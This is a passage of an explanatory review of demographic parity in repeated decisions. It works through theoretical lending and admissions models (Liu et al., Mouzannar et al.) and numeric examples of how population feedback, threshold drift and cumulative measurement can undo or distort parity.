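# Demographic parity in repeated decisions, and how population feedback can undo it

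## What demographic parity requires when decisions are repeated

Demographic parity is a rule for anyone who accepts some applicants and turns others away, such as a bank granting loans, an employer hiring staff or a university admitting students. It requires the same acceptance rate in every group. For two groups, A and B, the condition is

P(accepted | A) = P(accepted | B)

where the bar means "given membership of". A bank that lends to 30% of applicants from A must lend to 30% of applicants from B. Many papers call the same rule statistical parity. A stands here for the advantaged group, whose members more often meet the decision-maker's standard at the outset, and B for the disadvantaged one.

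Much of the research on demographic parity covers a single batch of applicants. But banks and universities make decisions repeatedly, and their earlier decisions help determine who applies next. A borrower's credit record improves with repayment and worsens with default, and someone who is refused may never apply again. Equal acceptance rates this year can therefore leave the groups further apart next year, or closer together. In work on long-term fairness, computer scientists study when each of these happens.

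### Parity, profit and equal opportunity

Demographic parity is easiest to understand beside two alternatives. One is the unconstrained policy, under which the decision-maker maximises gain in the current round and follows no fairness rule. If a lender earns u₊ on each repaid loan and loses u₋ on each default, its expected gain from lending to an applicant who will repay with probability p is p·u₊ − (1 − p)·u₋. This is positive when p exceeds the break-even point, u₋/(u₊ + u₋), so the unconstrained lender accepts every applicant above that point, whatever their group.

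The other alternative is equal opportunity, which Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed as an improvement on parity. It compares only qualified people, meaning those who would succeed if accepted:

P(accepted | qualified, A) = P(accepted | qualified, B)

A group's qualification rate is the share of its members who are qualified in this sense. Unequal qualification rates make the three policies differ. Suppose 60% of A and 40% of B would repay, and the lender knows exactly who would. The unconstrained lender then accepts 60% of A and 40% of B. Equal opportunity holds, since every qualified applicant in both groups gets a loan, but parity fails by 20 percentage points. The lender can achieve parity through under-acceptance, refusing a third of A's qualified applicants so that both rates are 40%, or through over-acceptance, lending to a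 third of B's unqualified applicants so that both rates are 60%. Mixtures of the two also work. The choice matters once decisions repeat, because loans that people cannot repay may damage their credit scores.

Hardt and colleagues raised two objections to parity based on cases like this. First, parity rules out even a perfect predictor whenever qualification rates differ between groups. Second, it constrains only how many applicants are approved in each group, so a lender could comply while choosing carefully within A and almost at random within B. This could happen without malice, since a lender with little data on B may be unable to choose better.

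Real lenders cannot see who will repay, so the unconstrained policy will often violate equal opportunity too. Hardt and colleagues worked through an example using 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, covering four racial groups, for a lender who breaks even when a borrower has an 82% chance of not defaulting. Under profit maximisation, black applicants who would not have defaulted had a much harder time qualifying than comparable applicants from other groups. Parity reversed this imbalance. A single race-blind cut-off kept 99.3% of the maximum profit, equal opportunity 92.8% and parity 69.8%. The parity figure does not predict what a bank would lose, because the example covers only one round of lending and counts a default on any of a person's accounts, which is far more common than a default on one new loan.

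### Why parity needs two thresholds

Lenders usually accept everyone who scores above a threshold. In a study of whether courts should detain defendants before trial, *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) proved that the best policy with no fairness rule applies one threshold to everybody's estimated probability, while the best policy under parity applies a separate threshold in each group. Parity requires accepting the same share of each group, and whatever that share is, the decision-maker does best by accepting the highest-scoring members of each group. If B's scores run lower, the top 30% of B begins at a lower score than the top 30% of A. *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) extends this kind of theorem to policies that enforce a fairness rule only in part.

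A single threshold holds every applicant to the same standard, which *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) treats as closer to the usual legal and economic understanding of fairness. But it generally produces unequal acceptance rates when the groups' distributions differ. Much of the disagreement about parity is over whether to give up equal standards or equal acceptance rates. Group-specific thresholds also "may face legal challenges", as Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) note in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*.

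Zhang, Tu and colleagues (2020), in *How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?*, derived the condition that determines how far apart the two groups' thresholds are. Under the best parity policy, applicants exactly at their group's threshold have an average chance of being qualified equal to the break-even point, where the average weights each group by its share of the population. The weights are population shares because raising the common acceptance rate slightly brings in people from both groups in proportion to group size. The decision-maker stops raising the rate when accepting these additional people no longer yields a net benefit overall.

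Under this condition, the smaller group's threshold must move further than the larger group's. For example, if A makes up 80% of the population, the break-even chance is 50%, and parity raises A's threshold to a 55% chance, then B's threshold must fall to 30%, because 0.8 × 55 + 0.2 × 30 = 50. B's threshold moves four times as far as A's, but A's acceptance rate still falls a little. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) contrasts parity on this point with a rule that aims only to improve the worse-off group's position and, in the paper's model, never lowers anyone's acceptance rate.

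### From one round to the next

A round consists of a set of decisions and the population's response to them. In the model of Zhang and colleagues, each group has a qualification rate at the start of the round. The decision-maker sees scores, which are an imperfect guide to qualification, then sets thresholds and decides whom to accept. People learn the result and respond. An accepted person may gain resources that help them stay qualified, or may feel less need to make an effort, and a rejected person may try harder or give up. These responses change each group's qualification rate and distribution of scores, so the decision-maker faces a new problem in the next round.

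Zhang and colleagues assume a myopic decision-maker, who maximises gain in the current round and ignores the effect on later rounds. The decision-maker's policy can be unconstrained, or it can be required to satisfy demographic parity or equal opportunity. Either fairness rule restricts current decisions but does not directly limit what happens to the population afterwards. Corbett-Davies and colleagues also leave out later effects. They say so explicitly, and call the quantity in their theorem "immediate utility" for that reason.

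### How parity can come undone

Claims that parity fails over time conflate several different events. In the first case, the decision-maker re-imposes the rule every round by setting new thresholds, so acceptance rates stay equal for as long as the rule lasts. However, the gaps in qualification rates and average scores can still widen, and fewer people from B may apply.

Researchers who write about long-term fairness usually mean one of these other gaps. According to *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies* (2025), measures of long-term fairness typically concern the qualifications each group eventually reaches. *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections* (2026) bounds the difference in mean scores. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) imposes constraints at every step, but they concern qualification rates, accuracy or equal opportunity.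 A lender could satisfy demographic parity in every round and still fail all of these tests.

These differences are easy to lose when summarizing a study. For example, *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections* credits Liu and colleagues with showing what happens when a decision-maker enforces parity repeatedly, but Liu and colleagues modelled one round of lending and its effect on average credit scores.

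A simulation in *Simulating Eutopia* (2026) suggests how a fairness rule can remain satisfied while participation falls. A lending system trained to satisfy equal opportunity met its target early. The constraint then stopped affecting its choices, the system behaved like an ordinary profit-maximiser, and women gradually stopped applying. The experiment used equal opportunity, so it supports the same worry about demographic parity only by analogy.

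The second possibility is that the thresholds stay fixed while the population changes, so the acceptance rates drift. Suppose scores in each group are normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and a mean of 0 in A and −0.5 in B. Thresholds of 0.524 for A and 0.024 for B accept 30% of each group. Now let A's mean rise to 0.1 and B's fall to −0.6.

| Situation | Threshold for A | Threshold for B | Acceptance rate, A | Acceptance rate, B |
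|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start, with parity | 0.524 | 0.024 | 30% | 30% |
| Means have moved, thresholds frozen | 0.524 | 0.024 | 34% | 27% |
| Means have moved, parity restored at 30% | 0.624 | −0.076 | 30% | 30% |
| Means have moved, one threshold for all | 0.524 | 0.524 | 34% | 13% |

If the thresholds stay fixed, acceptance rates that were equal end up about seven percentage points apart. Parity can be restored by widening the distance between the thresholds from 0.5 to 0.7, but anyone who looked only at the acceptance rates would miss that the groups had moved apart. The last row shows the effect of dropping the rule and returning to a single threshold of 0.524. Before the means moved, that threshold would have accepted 30% of A and 15% of B. After they moved, it produces a wider gap.

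Drift can also favour B. If B's mean had risen to 0 while A's stayed the same, the frozen thresholds would have accepted 49% of B and 30% of A, breaking parity when the groups became equal. If both means had moved by the same amount, the rates would have changed together and parity would have held.

Valdrighi and colleagues study the frozen case in a credit model because, they argue, an institution typically chooses its policy from historical data and then applies it to people the policy has since affected. In their model, a score rises after repayment, falls after default, and stays level or falls after a rejection. When the same people apply again under the same thresholds, the only applicants whose decisions can change are accepted borrowers who defaulted and fell below the threshold. Parity sets B's threshold at a lower chance of repayment than A's. Other things being equal, more of B's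 borrowers near the threshold will therefore default and fall below it, and B's acceptance rate will fall further than A's.

### Equal in every round, unequal in total

A decision-maker who meets parity exactly in each round may still not meet it over the whole period. This can happen with two rounds, if the number of applicants and the acceptance rate both change between them.

| | Accepted from A | Accepted from B |
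|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 50 of 100 (50%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Round 2 | 4 of 20 (20%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |
| Both rounds | 54 of 120 (45%) | 30 of 120 (25%) |

Each group sent 120 applicants, and the two groups' acceptance rates matched within each round. But A's overall rate was higher, because most of its applicants came when half were accepted, while most of B's came when a fifth were. *Adapting Static Fairness to Sequential Decision-Making* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2023) gives an extreme example. A bank first rejects its only applicant from A and all 100 from B. The rejections discourage B far more than A, so the next round brings 100 applicants from A and one from B, and the bank accepts them all. The rates are equal in both rounds, yet the bank has accepted 100 of 101 applicants from A and 1 of 101 from B.

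Adding up the gaps round by round gives zero here, while pooling all the applicants first gives a gap of 98 points. Xu and colleagues favour pooling because the round-by-round method gives each rejection in the crowded round a hundredth of the weight of the single acceptance in the thin one. Their case is strongest when the decision-maker's conduct changed who applied, as it did in their example. The round-by-round method has some merit when the timing was accidental, because every applicant faced the same odds as everyone else in their round.

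*Fairness Shields* (Cano, Henzinger and colleagues, 2024) identifies conditions that rule out this problem. The paper studies software that monitors a classifier and overrides some of its decisions to keep the gap in acceptance rates below a set limit. If the two groups supply equal numbers of applicants in every period, a limit that holds in each period also holds over all of them. The same is true for any other ratio of A to B that stays constant. The limit also holds overall if both groups' acceptance rates stay within the same narrow band in every period. If the decision-maker in the first example had accepted 30% of each group in both rounds, both groups' overall rates would have been 30%, however unevenly the applicants arrived.

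The guarantee does not hold outside such conditions, though failure may be uncommon. Cano and colleagues ran simulations with ten periods of 50 decisions each. No run met the equal-numbers condition in every period, but a period-by-period rule still kept the cumulative gap within its limit in about 96% of runs. However, the simulations drew applicants from a fixed distribution, so earlier decisions could not change who came later, and the results do not cover feedback like that in the bank example.

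Parity can also hold roughly overall but fail in a particular round. In *Towards Responsible AI*, Cano Córdoba (2025) imagines an employer with a permitted gap of 20 points who accepts 50% of one group and 35% of the other over the first 1,000 decisions. In the next 1,000, the employer could accept 50% and 72%. The second gap exceeds the limit on its own, but it compensates for the first. Quarterly and yearly checks of the same employer may therefore disagree, so an auditor has to choose the period before measuring anything.

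The period also has to be long enough. Cano Córdoba gives the example of six candidates, three from each group, where the employer hires one from the first group and two from the second. The acceptance rates differ by 33 points, but with so few candidates this is almost no evidence of a real difference in treatment. If every candidate had a 50% chance, the number hired would differ between the groups in 69% of such samples. After 1,000 decisions, split evenly between the groups, the same gap would be very unlikely to be due to chance, which seldom produces a gap of more than six or seven points at that size. Chance can still produce large gaps over 100 decisions. With 50 applicants from each group and a true acceptance rate of 50% for both, the gap exceeds ten points over a quarter of the time. Chance therefore probably explains some of the breaches that Cano and colleagues found over 100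 decisions, where the classifiers they tested, most of them trained with some fairness method, broke their parity limits of 5 to 20 points in 44% of cases.

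## Theory: how one round of equal lending changes credit scores

Demographic parity can lower the average credit score of the group it is meant to protect if it leads a bank to lend to many people who cannot repay. Liu and colleagues worked out when this happens, using a model with one bank, two groups and a single round of loans.

### The model

Each person has a credit score x. The share of group B with that score is π_B(x), and the bank accepts a fraction τ_B(x) of them. A person with score x repays with probability ρ(x) in either group, so the score carries all the relevant information about repayment. The bank's expected profit on a loan is again u(x) = u₊·ρ(x) − u₋·(1 − ρ(x)), and the borrower's expected change in score has the same form:

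Δ(x) = c₊·ρ(x) − c₋·(1 − ρ(x))

A repayment adds c₊ points and a default removes c₋. Rejected applicants keep their old scores, so the change in B's mean score is a sum over the people the bank accepts:

Δμ_B = Σ π_B(x)·τ_B(x)·Δ(x)

The bank looks only at its total profit. If B makes up a share g of the population, that profit is

U = (1 − g)·Σ π_A(x)·τ_A(x)·u(x) + g·Σ π_B(x)·τ_B(x)·u(x)

The bank maximises U either with no fairness rule or subject to demographic parity or equal opportunity. B's share of the population affects the bank's profit but does not appear in the formula for B's mean score. When B is small, a policy can therefore cost the bank little and still greatly harm B's members on average.

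The table gives an example with three kinds of applicant. A repayment adds 75 points to the borrower's score and a default subtracts 150, so a loan raises the expected score if the chance of repayment is above 2/3. A default costs the bank four times what it earns on a repaid loan, so the bank breaks even when the chance of repayment is 0.8. The bank's profit is in units of what it earns on one repaid loan.

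| Chance of repaying | Share of A | Share of B | Bank's expected profit | Borrower's expected score change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 90% | 30% | +0.5 | +52.5 |
| 0.75 | 0% | 20% | −0.25 | +18.75 |
| 0.4 | 10% | 50% | −2 | −60 |

The bank's and the applicant's interests agree in the first and last rows. They conflict in the middle row, where a loan would help the applicant but the bank expects to lose money.

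### The outcome curve

Liu and colleagues prove that when u and Δ both rise with the score, accepting the highest scorers first is best for both the bank's profit and the group's mean score at any given acceptance rate. The acceptance rate alone then determines what happens to B, so a graph of Δμ_B against that rate, which they call the outcome curve, covers every policy worth considering. Because the bank always picks B's highest scorers, any harm comes from the number of loans and not from careless selection within B, which worried Hardt and colleagues.

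The curve is concave, meaning that its slope never increases. As the acceptance rate rises, the bank lends to people with lower and lower scores, and the slope at each point is the expected score change of the next person accepted. The first borrowers raise the mean, later ones raise it by less, and eventually each new borrower lowers it.

| Acceptance rate in B | Change in B's mean score | Point on the curve |
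|---|---|---|
| 30% | +15.75 | Unconstrained bank |
| 50% | +19.5 | Peak |
| 56.25% | +15.75 | Relative harm begins |
| 82.5% | 0 | Active harm begins |
| 100% | −10.5 | Everyone accepted |

Active harm is a fall in the group's mean score. Relative harm is a change worse than the unconstrained bank would have produced, even if the mean rises. In the example, any approval rate between 30% and 56.25% leaves B better off than the unconstrained bank does. Between 56.25% and 82.5%, B's mean rises by less than it would have without the rule, and above 82.5% it falls. Relative harm also occurs below 30%, where the bank refuses people it would ordinarily accept.

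Liu and colleagues assume that every loan the bank expects to profit from also raises the borrower's expected score. The unconstrained bank then accepts only people with a positive Δ, so the sum of the changes cannot be negative and the bank cannot cause active harm. In their linear model, the assumption requires u₋/u₊ to be larger than c₋/c₊, and in the example the two ratios are 4 and 2. They defend the assumption by arguing that a bank loses the sum it lent when a borrower defaults, but earns only the interest when the borrower repays.

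A lender that gains as much from a repayment as it loses from a default would violate the assumption. It would break even at a 50% chance of repayment, so it would accept someone with a 60% chance, whose score would fall by 15 points on average. The result also does not show that the unconstrained bank serves B well. In the example, the bank lends to only 30% of B, short of the peak, and refuses the 20% of B who would have gained from a loan.

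### Why parity over-lends to a small group

The bank's best common acceptance rate lies between the rates it would set for each group separately, here 30% for B and 90% for A. As the bank raises the common rate from 30%, it gains profitable customers in A but also takes on unprofitable ones in B. How far it raises the rate depends on how many of each there are.

Group B's share of the population determines whether the bank raises its acceptance rate for both groups from 50% to 90%. If B is 18% of the population, the increase adds about 33 borrowers from A per 100 applicants, who earn the bank 16.4 units, and about 7 from B, who cost it 14.4. The increase is profitable, so the bank accepts 90% of both groups, and B's mean score falls by 4.5 points. If B is 25% of the population, the same increase adds 30 borrowers from A, who earn the bank 15 units, and 10 from B, who cost it 20. The bank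 therefore stops at 50%, and B's mean score rises by 19.5 points, the most that any policy could achieve.

The switch comes when B's share is 20%. In general, parity pushes B's acceptance rate above a chosen level, such as the point where active harm begins, whenever B's share is below

profit on A's next applicant / (profit on A's next applicant + loss on B's next applicant)

which in the example is 0.5/(0.5 + 2). Liu and colleagues prove that such a cut-off exists for any level between the two unconstrained rates. Active harm therefore requires two conditions. Lending to B at the rate that the bank would choose for A must lower B's mean score, and B must be small enough for the bank to bear the losses. If the unconstrained bank accepted only 70% of A, parity could not cause active harm in this example, however small B was.

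Parity improves on the unconstrained policy when B's share falls in a middle range, from 20% to two-thirds in the example. Above two-thirds, losses on B's middle applicants outweigh the profits from A, so the bank achieves parity by cutting A's acceptance rate to 30%. B then does exactly as well as it would have with no rule.

Group A's scores also change, which affects the gap between the groups. The unconstrained bank raises A's mean by 47.25 points, and the gap grows by 31.5. With B at 18%, parity leaves A's gain unchanged and the gap grows by 51.75. With B at 25%, the gap grows by only 6.75, mostly because A gains less. The bank now refuses 40% of A's members, each with a 90% chance of repaying, and A's gain falls to 26.25 points. For someone who cares about the gap, this result is much better than the unconstrained one, but B's gain is less than four points larger.

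Partly enforcing parity can avoid much of this. Liu and colleagues also consider a bank that pays a penalty proportional to the difference in acceptance rates. In the example with B at 18%, a moderate penalty leads the bank to accept B's middle applicants, on whom it loses little, but not those with a 40% chance of repaying. B's acceptance rate rises to 50% and its mean score increases by 19.5 points, while A loses nothing. The acceptance rates still differ by 40 percentage points. A penalty large enough to eliminate that difference brings back the active harm.

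### The simulation on 2003 credit scores

Liu and colleagues then applied the model to the 301,536 American credit scores that Hardt and colleagues had used, which run from 300 to 850. They kept the white and black groups and used national population figures to set their shares at 82% and 18%. The data record whether each person fell at least 90 days behind on any account in the following 18 to 24 months, which gives a repayment rate for each score. Liu and colleagues let these rates differ between the groups, although the theory assumes they are the same. A repayment again added 75 points and a default removed 150.

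When a default cost the bank four times what a repayment earned, demographic parity caused active harm to the black group. The unconstrained policy and equal opportunity raised the group's expected mean score by similar amounts. When a default cost ten times as much as a repayment earned, none of the three policies caused active harm.

Parity is safer for borrowers when defaults cost the bank more, because the bank then lends more cautiously. Its break-even chance of repayment rises from 0.8 to about 0.91, so it accepts fewer people from the white group, and each bad loan that parity requires in the black group becomes more expensive. Both effects lower the common acceptance rate. They do not move the point where active harm begins, which depends on the borrowers' chances of repaying and on the 75- and 150-point score changes, not on the bank's profits. In the simulation, the two effects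 were enough to keep the acceptance rate below that point.

The three-score example behaves the same way. If B is 18% of the population and a default costs the bank six times what a repayment earns, the bank stops at 50%, and B gains 19.5 points instead of losing 4.5. At eight times, the bank stops at 30%, and parity no longer benefits B.

A bank facing a ratio of 10 also turns away more people whose scores would rise, on average, if they got a loan. It rejects everyone in this group whose chance of repaying is between 2/3 and 0.91. At a ratio of 4 that range ends at 0.8, so the unconstrained bank already lends to most of the people who would benefit, and parity has fewer left to reach. When Liu and colleagues abridged the paper in 2019, they described only the simulation with a ratio of 4, in which parity fails, and left out the one in which it does not.

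The simulation uses real people's score distributions and repayment rates, but its changes in score are assumptions, because nobody gave these people loans under parity and tracked their scores afterwards. Over-lending also depends on B's share of the population. Valdrighi and colleagues, working with the same data, used the sample's own mix of 88% white and 12% black people. All else being equal, a smaller share for B makes over-lending under parity more likely.

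### Equal opportunity can do better or worse

Equal opportunity requires the bank to accept the same share of each group's repayers. In the three-score example, 62% of B and 85% of A would repay. When B is 18% of the population, the most profitable policy under this rule accepts 50% of B and 64% of A, including about 68% of the repayers in each group. B's mean score rises by 19.5 points, whereas demographic parity would have lowered it by 4.5.

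The order reverses if B is 10% of the population. Under equal opportunity, the bank then accepts 93% of B, because so many of A's repayers are already getting loans, and B's mean falls by 6.1 points. Under parity, the bank still accepts 90% of B, and the mean falls by 4.5 points. Both rules lead the bank to over-lend to a group that is small enough, and neither rule always results in less lending than the other.

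Liu and colleagues found one setting in which equal opportunity is reliably safer than parity. Suppose that B's scores have the same distribution as A's, shifted downwards, and that the chance of repayment rises linearly with the score. Suppose also that accepting everyone in B with an above-average score would raise B's mean score. Then, for a range of group sizes, parity causes active harm while equal opportunity brings an improvement. Whenever parity brings an improvement in this setting, equal opportunity does too.

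Equal opportunity can also fail in the opposite direction, by giving B fewer loans than the unconstrained bank would. Parity never does this so long as the unconstrained bank accepts a smaller share of B than of A. The failure arises when scores within B vary widely. In an example based on a construction by Liu and colleagues, 80% of B have a score of 5 out of 6 and the rest have a 1, while 90% of A have a 5 and the rest have a 3. The bank breaks even at a score of 4, and the chance of repaying is proportional to the score. The unconstrained bank accepts only applicants with a 5. It reaches 95% of B's repayers and 94% of A's, because few of B's rejected members would have repaid. B is therefore the favoured group under equal opportunity, although its acceptance rate is ten points lower, and the bank responds by refusing some of B's applicants with a 5.

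### When the bank underestimates B

The results so far assume that the bank knows each applicant's chance of repaying. Liu and colleagues prove that if the bank systematically underestimates scores in B, it accepts fewer people from B under both the unconstrained policy and parity. The same holds for equal opportunity under an extra condition. They conclude that such errors widen the range of cases in which a fairness rule helps.

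One reason is that the unconstrained policy becomes worse for B. Suppose the bank mistakes half of B's best applicants for people with a 75% chance of repaying. Without the constraint, it accepts only 15% of B and raises the group's mean score by about 7.9 points. Any acceptance rate between 15% and 69% would now raise the mean by more than that, compared with a range of 30% to 56% before the mistake.

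The other reason is that the bank lends more cautiously under parity. If it believes that B's weakest applicants repay 30% of the time, when they actually repay 40% of the time, it expects to lose 2.5 units on each of them instead of 2. With B at 18%, the bank will no longer accept those losses in order to lend to more of A's customers. Its mistake protects B from over-lending, because it stops at 50% and B gains 19.5 points.

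This argument depends on the direction of the error. By the same reasoning, a bank that overestimated B's weakest applicants would over-lend more readily. Liu and colleagues do not estimate how much real lenders underestimate any group, so their result is a reason to measure the error before judging a parity rule.

### How much depends on the assumptions

The change in scores depends heavily on the sizes of the rewards and penalties. Valdrighi and colleagues tried repayment gains of 37.5, 75 and 150 points, with the default penalty fixed at 150, and in their simulations they also deducted 50 points for a rejection. The table applies those values to the three-score example one at a time. None of them affects the bank's profit in the current round, so the bank makes the same decisions in every row.

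| Assumption about scores | Unconstrained, 30% of B accepted | Parity with B at 25%, 50% accepted | Parity with B at 18%, 90% accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repayment adds 75, rejection is free | +15.75 | +19.5 | −4.5 |
| Repayment adds 37.5, rejection is free | +5.6 | +3.75 | −26.25 |
| Repayment adds 150, rejection is free | +36 | +51 | +39 |
| Repayment adds 75, rejection costs 50 | −19.25 | −5.5 | −9.5 |

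Over-lending leaves B slightly better off than the unconstrained policy does if a repayment adds 150 points, but even the moderate version of parity does relative harm if a repayment adds only 37.5. Schwöbel and Remmers (2022) observe in *The Long Arc of Fairness*, a review of fairness measures, that the function giving the expected change in score is difficult to construct in practice. Without that function, we can't tell which row of the table describes a real market.

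The model assumes that rejection leaves a credit score unchanged. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a refused application may lower a score, but consider the effect small compared with that of a default. This seems reasonable for credit scores, and none of the comparisons in the first row would change if each rejection lowered a score by five points. In other settings, rejection could do more damage. If it lowered a score by 50 points, the unconstrained bank would cause active harm, since it rejects 70% of B, and both versions of parity would be better for B. The unconstrained policy and the 90% version of parity are equally good for B when a rejection lowers a score by about 34 points.

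Liu and colleagues show how to account for a drop in score after rejection. The gain from acceptance becomes the difference in score change between acceptance and rejection, and the whole outcome curve shifts downwards. Their results still hold if that difference rises with the score and the unconstrained bank does not lower the group's mean score. In the example, the second condition fails once a rejection lowers a score by more than 22.5 points.

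The theory measures harm only by the change in a group's mean score, which can fall even when most members gain. When the bank accepts 90% of B in the original example, 58 of every 100 members repay and gain 75 points, 32 default and lose 150, and 10 are rejected. The mean falls by 4.5 points. Under the unconstrained policy, 27 gain and 3 lose. Whether parity harmed B depends on how one weighs the 31 additional people who gain against the 29 additional people who default. Liu and colleagues list the spread of outcomes and the effects on individuals as questions for later work.

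The credit score is also an imperfect measure of well-being, though the model treats the two as equivalent, as Schwöbel and Remmers point out. A borrower may have used the loan to start a business or repair a house, and the score does not measure that benefit. Liu and colleagues note that many of their results still hold if Δ stands for a change in well-being more generally. But the values of Δ would then differ, as would the acceptance rate at which harm begins.

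**The model covers one round.** Liu and colleagues chose a single round because designers usually know when they will next review a system, and because wider economic changes may outweigh the effects of lending over longer periods. They note that one could apply the model repeatedly, but did not do so. Some later papers wrongly describe it as a model of repeated decisions, and others call its effects long-term. According to *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of research on predictions that change what they predict, the model is meant to show "long-term negative effects" on disadvantaged groups. The original wording encourages this reading, because Liu and colleagues call any rise in the mean after one round "long-term improvement".

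A second round of lending could change the bank's calculation as well as the borrowers' scores. Valdrighi and colleagues applied each policy again to the population it had produced, with a default costing five times what a repayment earned. Black borrowers who had repaid were safer customers in the second round, so lending to some people just below the break-even point reduced the bank's later losses. A penalty on unequal acceptance rates did not recover its cost in this way. It also led the bank to refuse white applicants, who were the majority, and the bank's later results were best when it gave parity no weight.

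However, the bank's results can improve while borrowers become worse off. In an extreme case where scores could only fall, Valdrighi and colleagues simulated a rule that raised the black group's acceptance rate without lowering anyone else's. As black applicants became less likely to repay, the bank's accuracy improved because it correctly rejected more of them.

Models that cover longer periods also have to account for changes in who applies. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) summarises work by Cohen and colleagues in which lending policy affects both the demand for loans and the mix of applicants. In that work, fixed fairness rules can have unintended long-run effects on how outcomes are distributed. Liu and colleagues' model cannot produce such effects because the same people are present before and after the loans, and only their scores change.

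## Theory: many rounds when both groups respond alike

Even when two groups respond to decisions in the same way, demographic parity can bring them to equality, leave the gap between them in place, or lower the better-off group to the level of the other. Mouzannar, Ohannessian and Srebro (2018), in *From Fair Decision Making To Social Equality*, worked out when each outcome occurs, using a model that runs for any number of rounds. They replaced Liu and colleagues' credit score with two categories, qualified and unqualified, so a single number, the qualification rate, describes each group.

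### The model

An institution can tell exactly who is qualified. It gains from each qualified person it accepts and loses from each unqualified one. After every round, a group's qualification rate q changes as follows:

next q = q·f₁(a₁, a₀) + (1 − q)·f₀(a₁, a₀)

Here f₁ is the chance that a qualified person stays qualified, and f₀ is the chance that an unqualified person becomes qualified. With q = 60%, f₁ = 0.9 and f₀ = 0.1, q in the next round is 54% + 4% = 58%. Both chances may depend on the institution's decisions. The share of the group that is qualified and accepted is a₁, the share that is unqualified and accepted is a₀, and the two add up to the group's acceptance rate.

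The functions f₁ and f₀ are the same for A and B, so the groups differ only in where they start. Each group responds only to its own treatment. In university admissions, each round has a new cohort of applicants, who respond to what happened to the previous cohort. The equation would also fit a society in which only the mix of applicants changes and the people themselves stay the same, but Mouzannar and colleagues assume that the change is real when they discuss equality between groups.

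Most of the proofs assume that change is gradual and continuous. Without sudden jumps, a group that is behind can catch up with the other but never overtake it. The paper's example of gradual change is the share of Americans aged 25 and over with a bachelor's degree, which rose from 13% to 32% for men and from 8% to 33% for women between 1967 and 2015. The example fits the assumption imperfectly, since women ended slightly ahead.

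### Under-acceptance and over-acceptance

Suppose the groups are the same size, 60% of A and 30% of B are qualified, and each qualified person accepted earns the institution 1. With no fairness rule, it accepts everyone who is qualified and nobody else. Under parity, as in Liu and colleagues' model, the best common acceptance rate lies between the rates it would choose for each group separately, which here are 60% for A and 30% for B.

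Within that range, raising the common rate by one percentage point brings in one more qualified person per 100 members of A and one more unqualified person per 100 members of B. With equal groups, this pays if the gain from the first exceeds the loss from the second. The trade is the same at every point in the range, so the institution goes all the way to one end:

- If an unqualified person costs 0.5, it accepts 60% of both groups. This is over-acceptance. It takes everyone qualified, plus 30 of the 70 unqualified people in every 100 members of B, or 43% of them.
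- If an unqualified person costs 2, it accepts 30% of both groups. This is under-acceptance. It takes nobody unqualified, but refuses half of A's qualified members.

The same comparison set the cut-off in the lending model. For groups of any size, the institution over-accepts when

A's share of the population × gain > B's share of the population × loss

This condition does not depend on the qualification rates. If group A makes up 82% of the population and group B 18%, as in Liu and colleagues' simulation, the institution over-accepts whenever a mistake costs less than about 4.6 times what a success earns. That agrees with their results, in which parity led to harmful over-lending at a ratio of 4 but not at 10.

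### When the groups would become equal anyway

Sometimes the unconstrained policy closes the gap by itself. Suppose f₁ is 0.9 and f₀ is 0.1 whenever the institution accepts only qualified people. Then a group with qualification rate q has a rate of 0.1 + 0.8q in the next round. Both groups move towards 50%, and the gap shrinks by a fifth each round.

Under-acceptance preserves this result. It accepts the same share of both groups and nobody unqualified, so a₁ and a₀ are identical in A and B. The two groups therefore have the same f₁ and the same f₀, and subtracting one group's equation from the other's leaves

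next gap = gap × (f₁ − f₀)

Since f₁ and f₀ are probabilities, the gap shrinks unless one of them is 1 and the other 0. In their first theorem, Mouzannar and colleagues prove that if the unconstrained policy steadily closes the gap between the groups, under-acceptance does too. But the institution earns less in every round until the gap has closed, because it turns away qualified members of A. In the example, it earns 30 units per 100 people in the first round instead of 45, and it forgoes 75 units over all rounds. The qualification rates change just as they would have with no rule, so neither group benefits from the institution's loss.

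The effect of over-acceptance is less predictable. The institution treats A's members as it would without the rule, so the outcome depends on how B responds when the institution accepts some of B's unqualified members. Those members might learn on the job, which would raise f₀. Or B's qualified members might see that acceptance no longer takes much effort and let their skills lapse, which would lower f₁. The table uses f₀ = 0.1 + 0.5a₀ for the first response and f₁ = 0.9 − 0.8a₀ for the second, leaving the other function unchanged in each case.

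| Qualification rate at the start of | A | B, no rule | B, over-acceptance helps | B, over-acceptance discourages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 60% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Round 2 | 58% | 34% | 44.5% | 26.8% |
| Round 3 | 56.4% | 37.2% | 49.3% | 24.8% |
| Round 4 | 55.1% | 39.8% | 51.3% | 23.5% |
| Long run | 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% |

In the last column, parity keeps the groups from reaching the equal qualification rates they would have reached without it. The institution permanently accepts 50% of each group, including a third of B's unqualified members, and B's qualification rate stays at half of A's. Mouzannar and colleagues show that over-acceptance cannot prevent equality if both chances change slowly enough as acceptance rates change, but they have no guarantee for the general case.

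When over-acceptance helps, it can benefit the institution as well. Compared with having no rule, its total gain over all rounds changes by

B's share × [gain × (sum of the gaps without the rule) − (gain + loss) × (sum of the gaps under over-acceptance)]

The gaps in the table's third column sum to 1.5, and those in the fourth sum to about 0.59. With a gain of 1 and a loss of 0.5, the institution finishes about 30 units ahead per 100 people under parity. It earns only 37.5 units in the first round, against 45 without the rule, but it earns more in every later round and has made up the initial shortfall by the end of the fourth. The idea of the second theorem is that parity raises the institution's total gain if the groups would converge slowly by themselves and over-acceptance brings them together quickly enough. A myopic institution would still not adopt parity voluntarily, because parity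 lowers its first-round earnings.

### When the groups would stay apart

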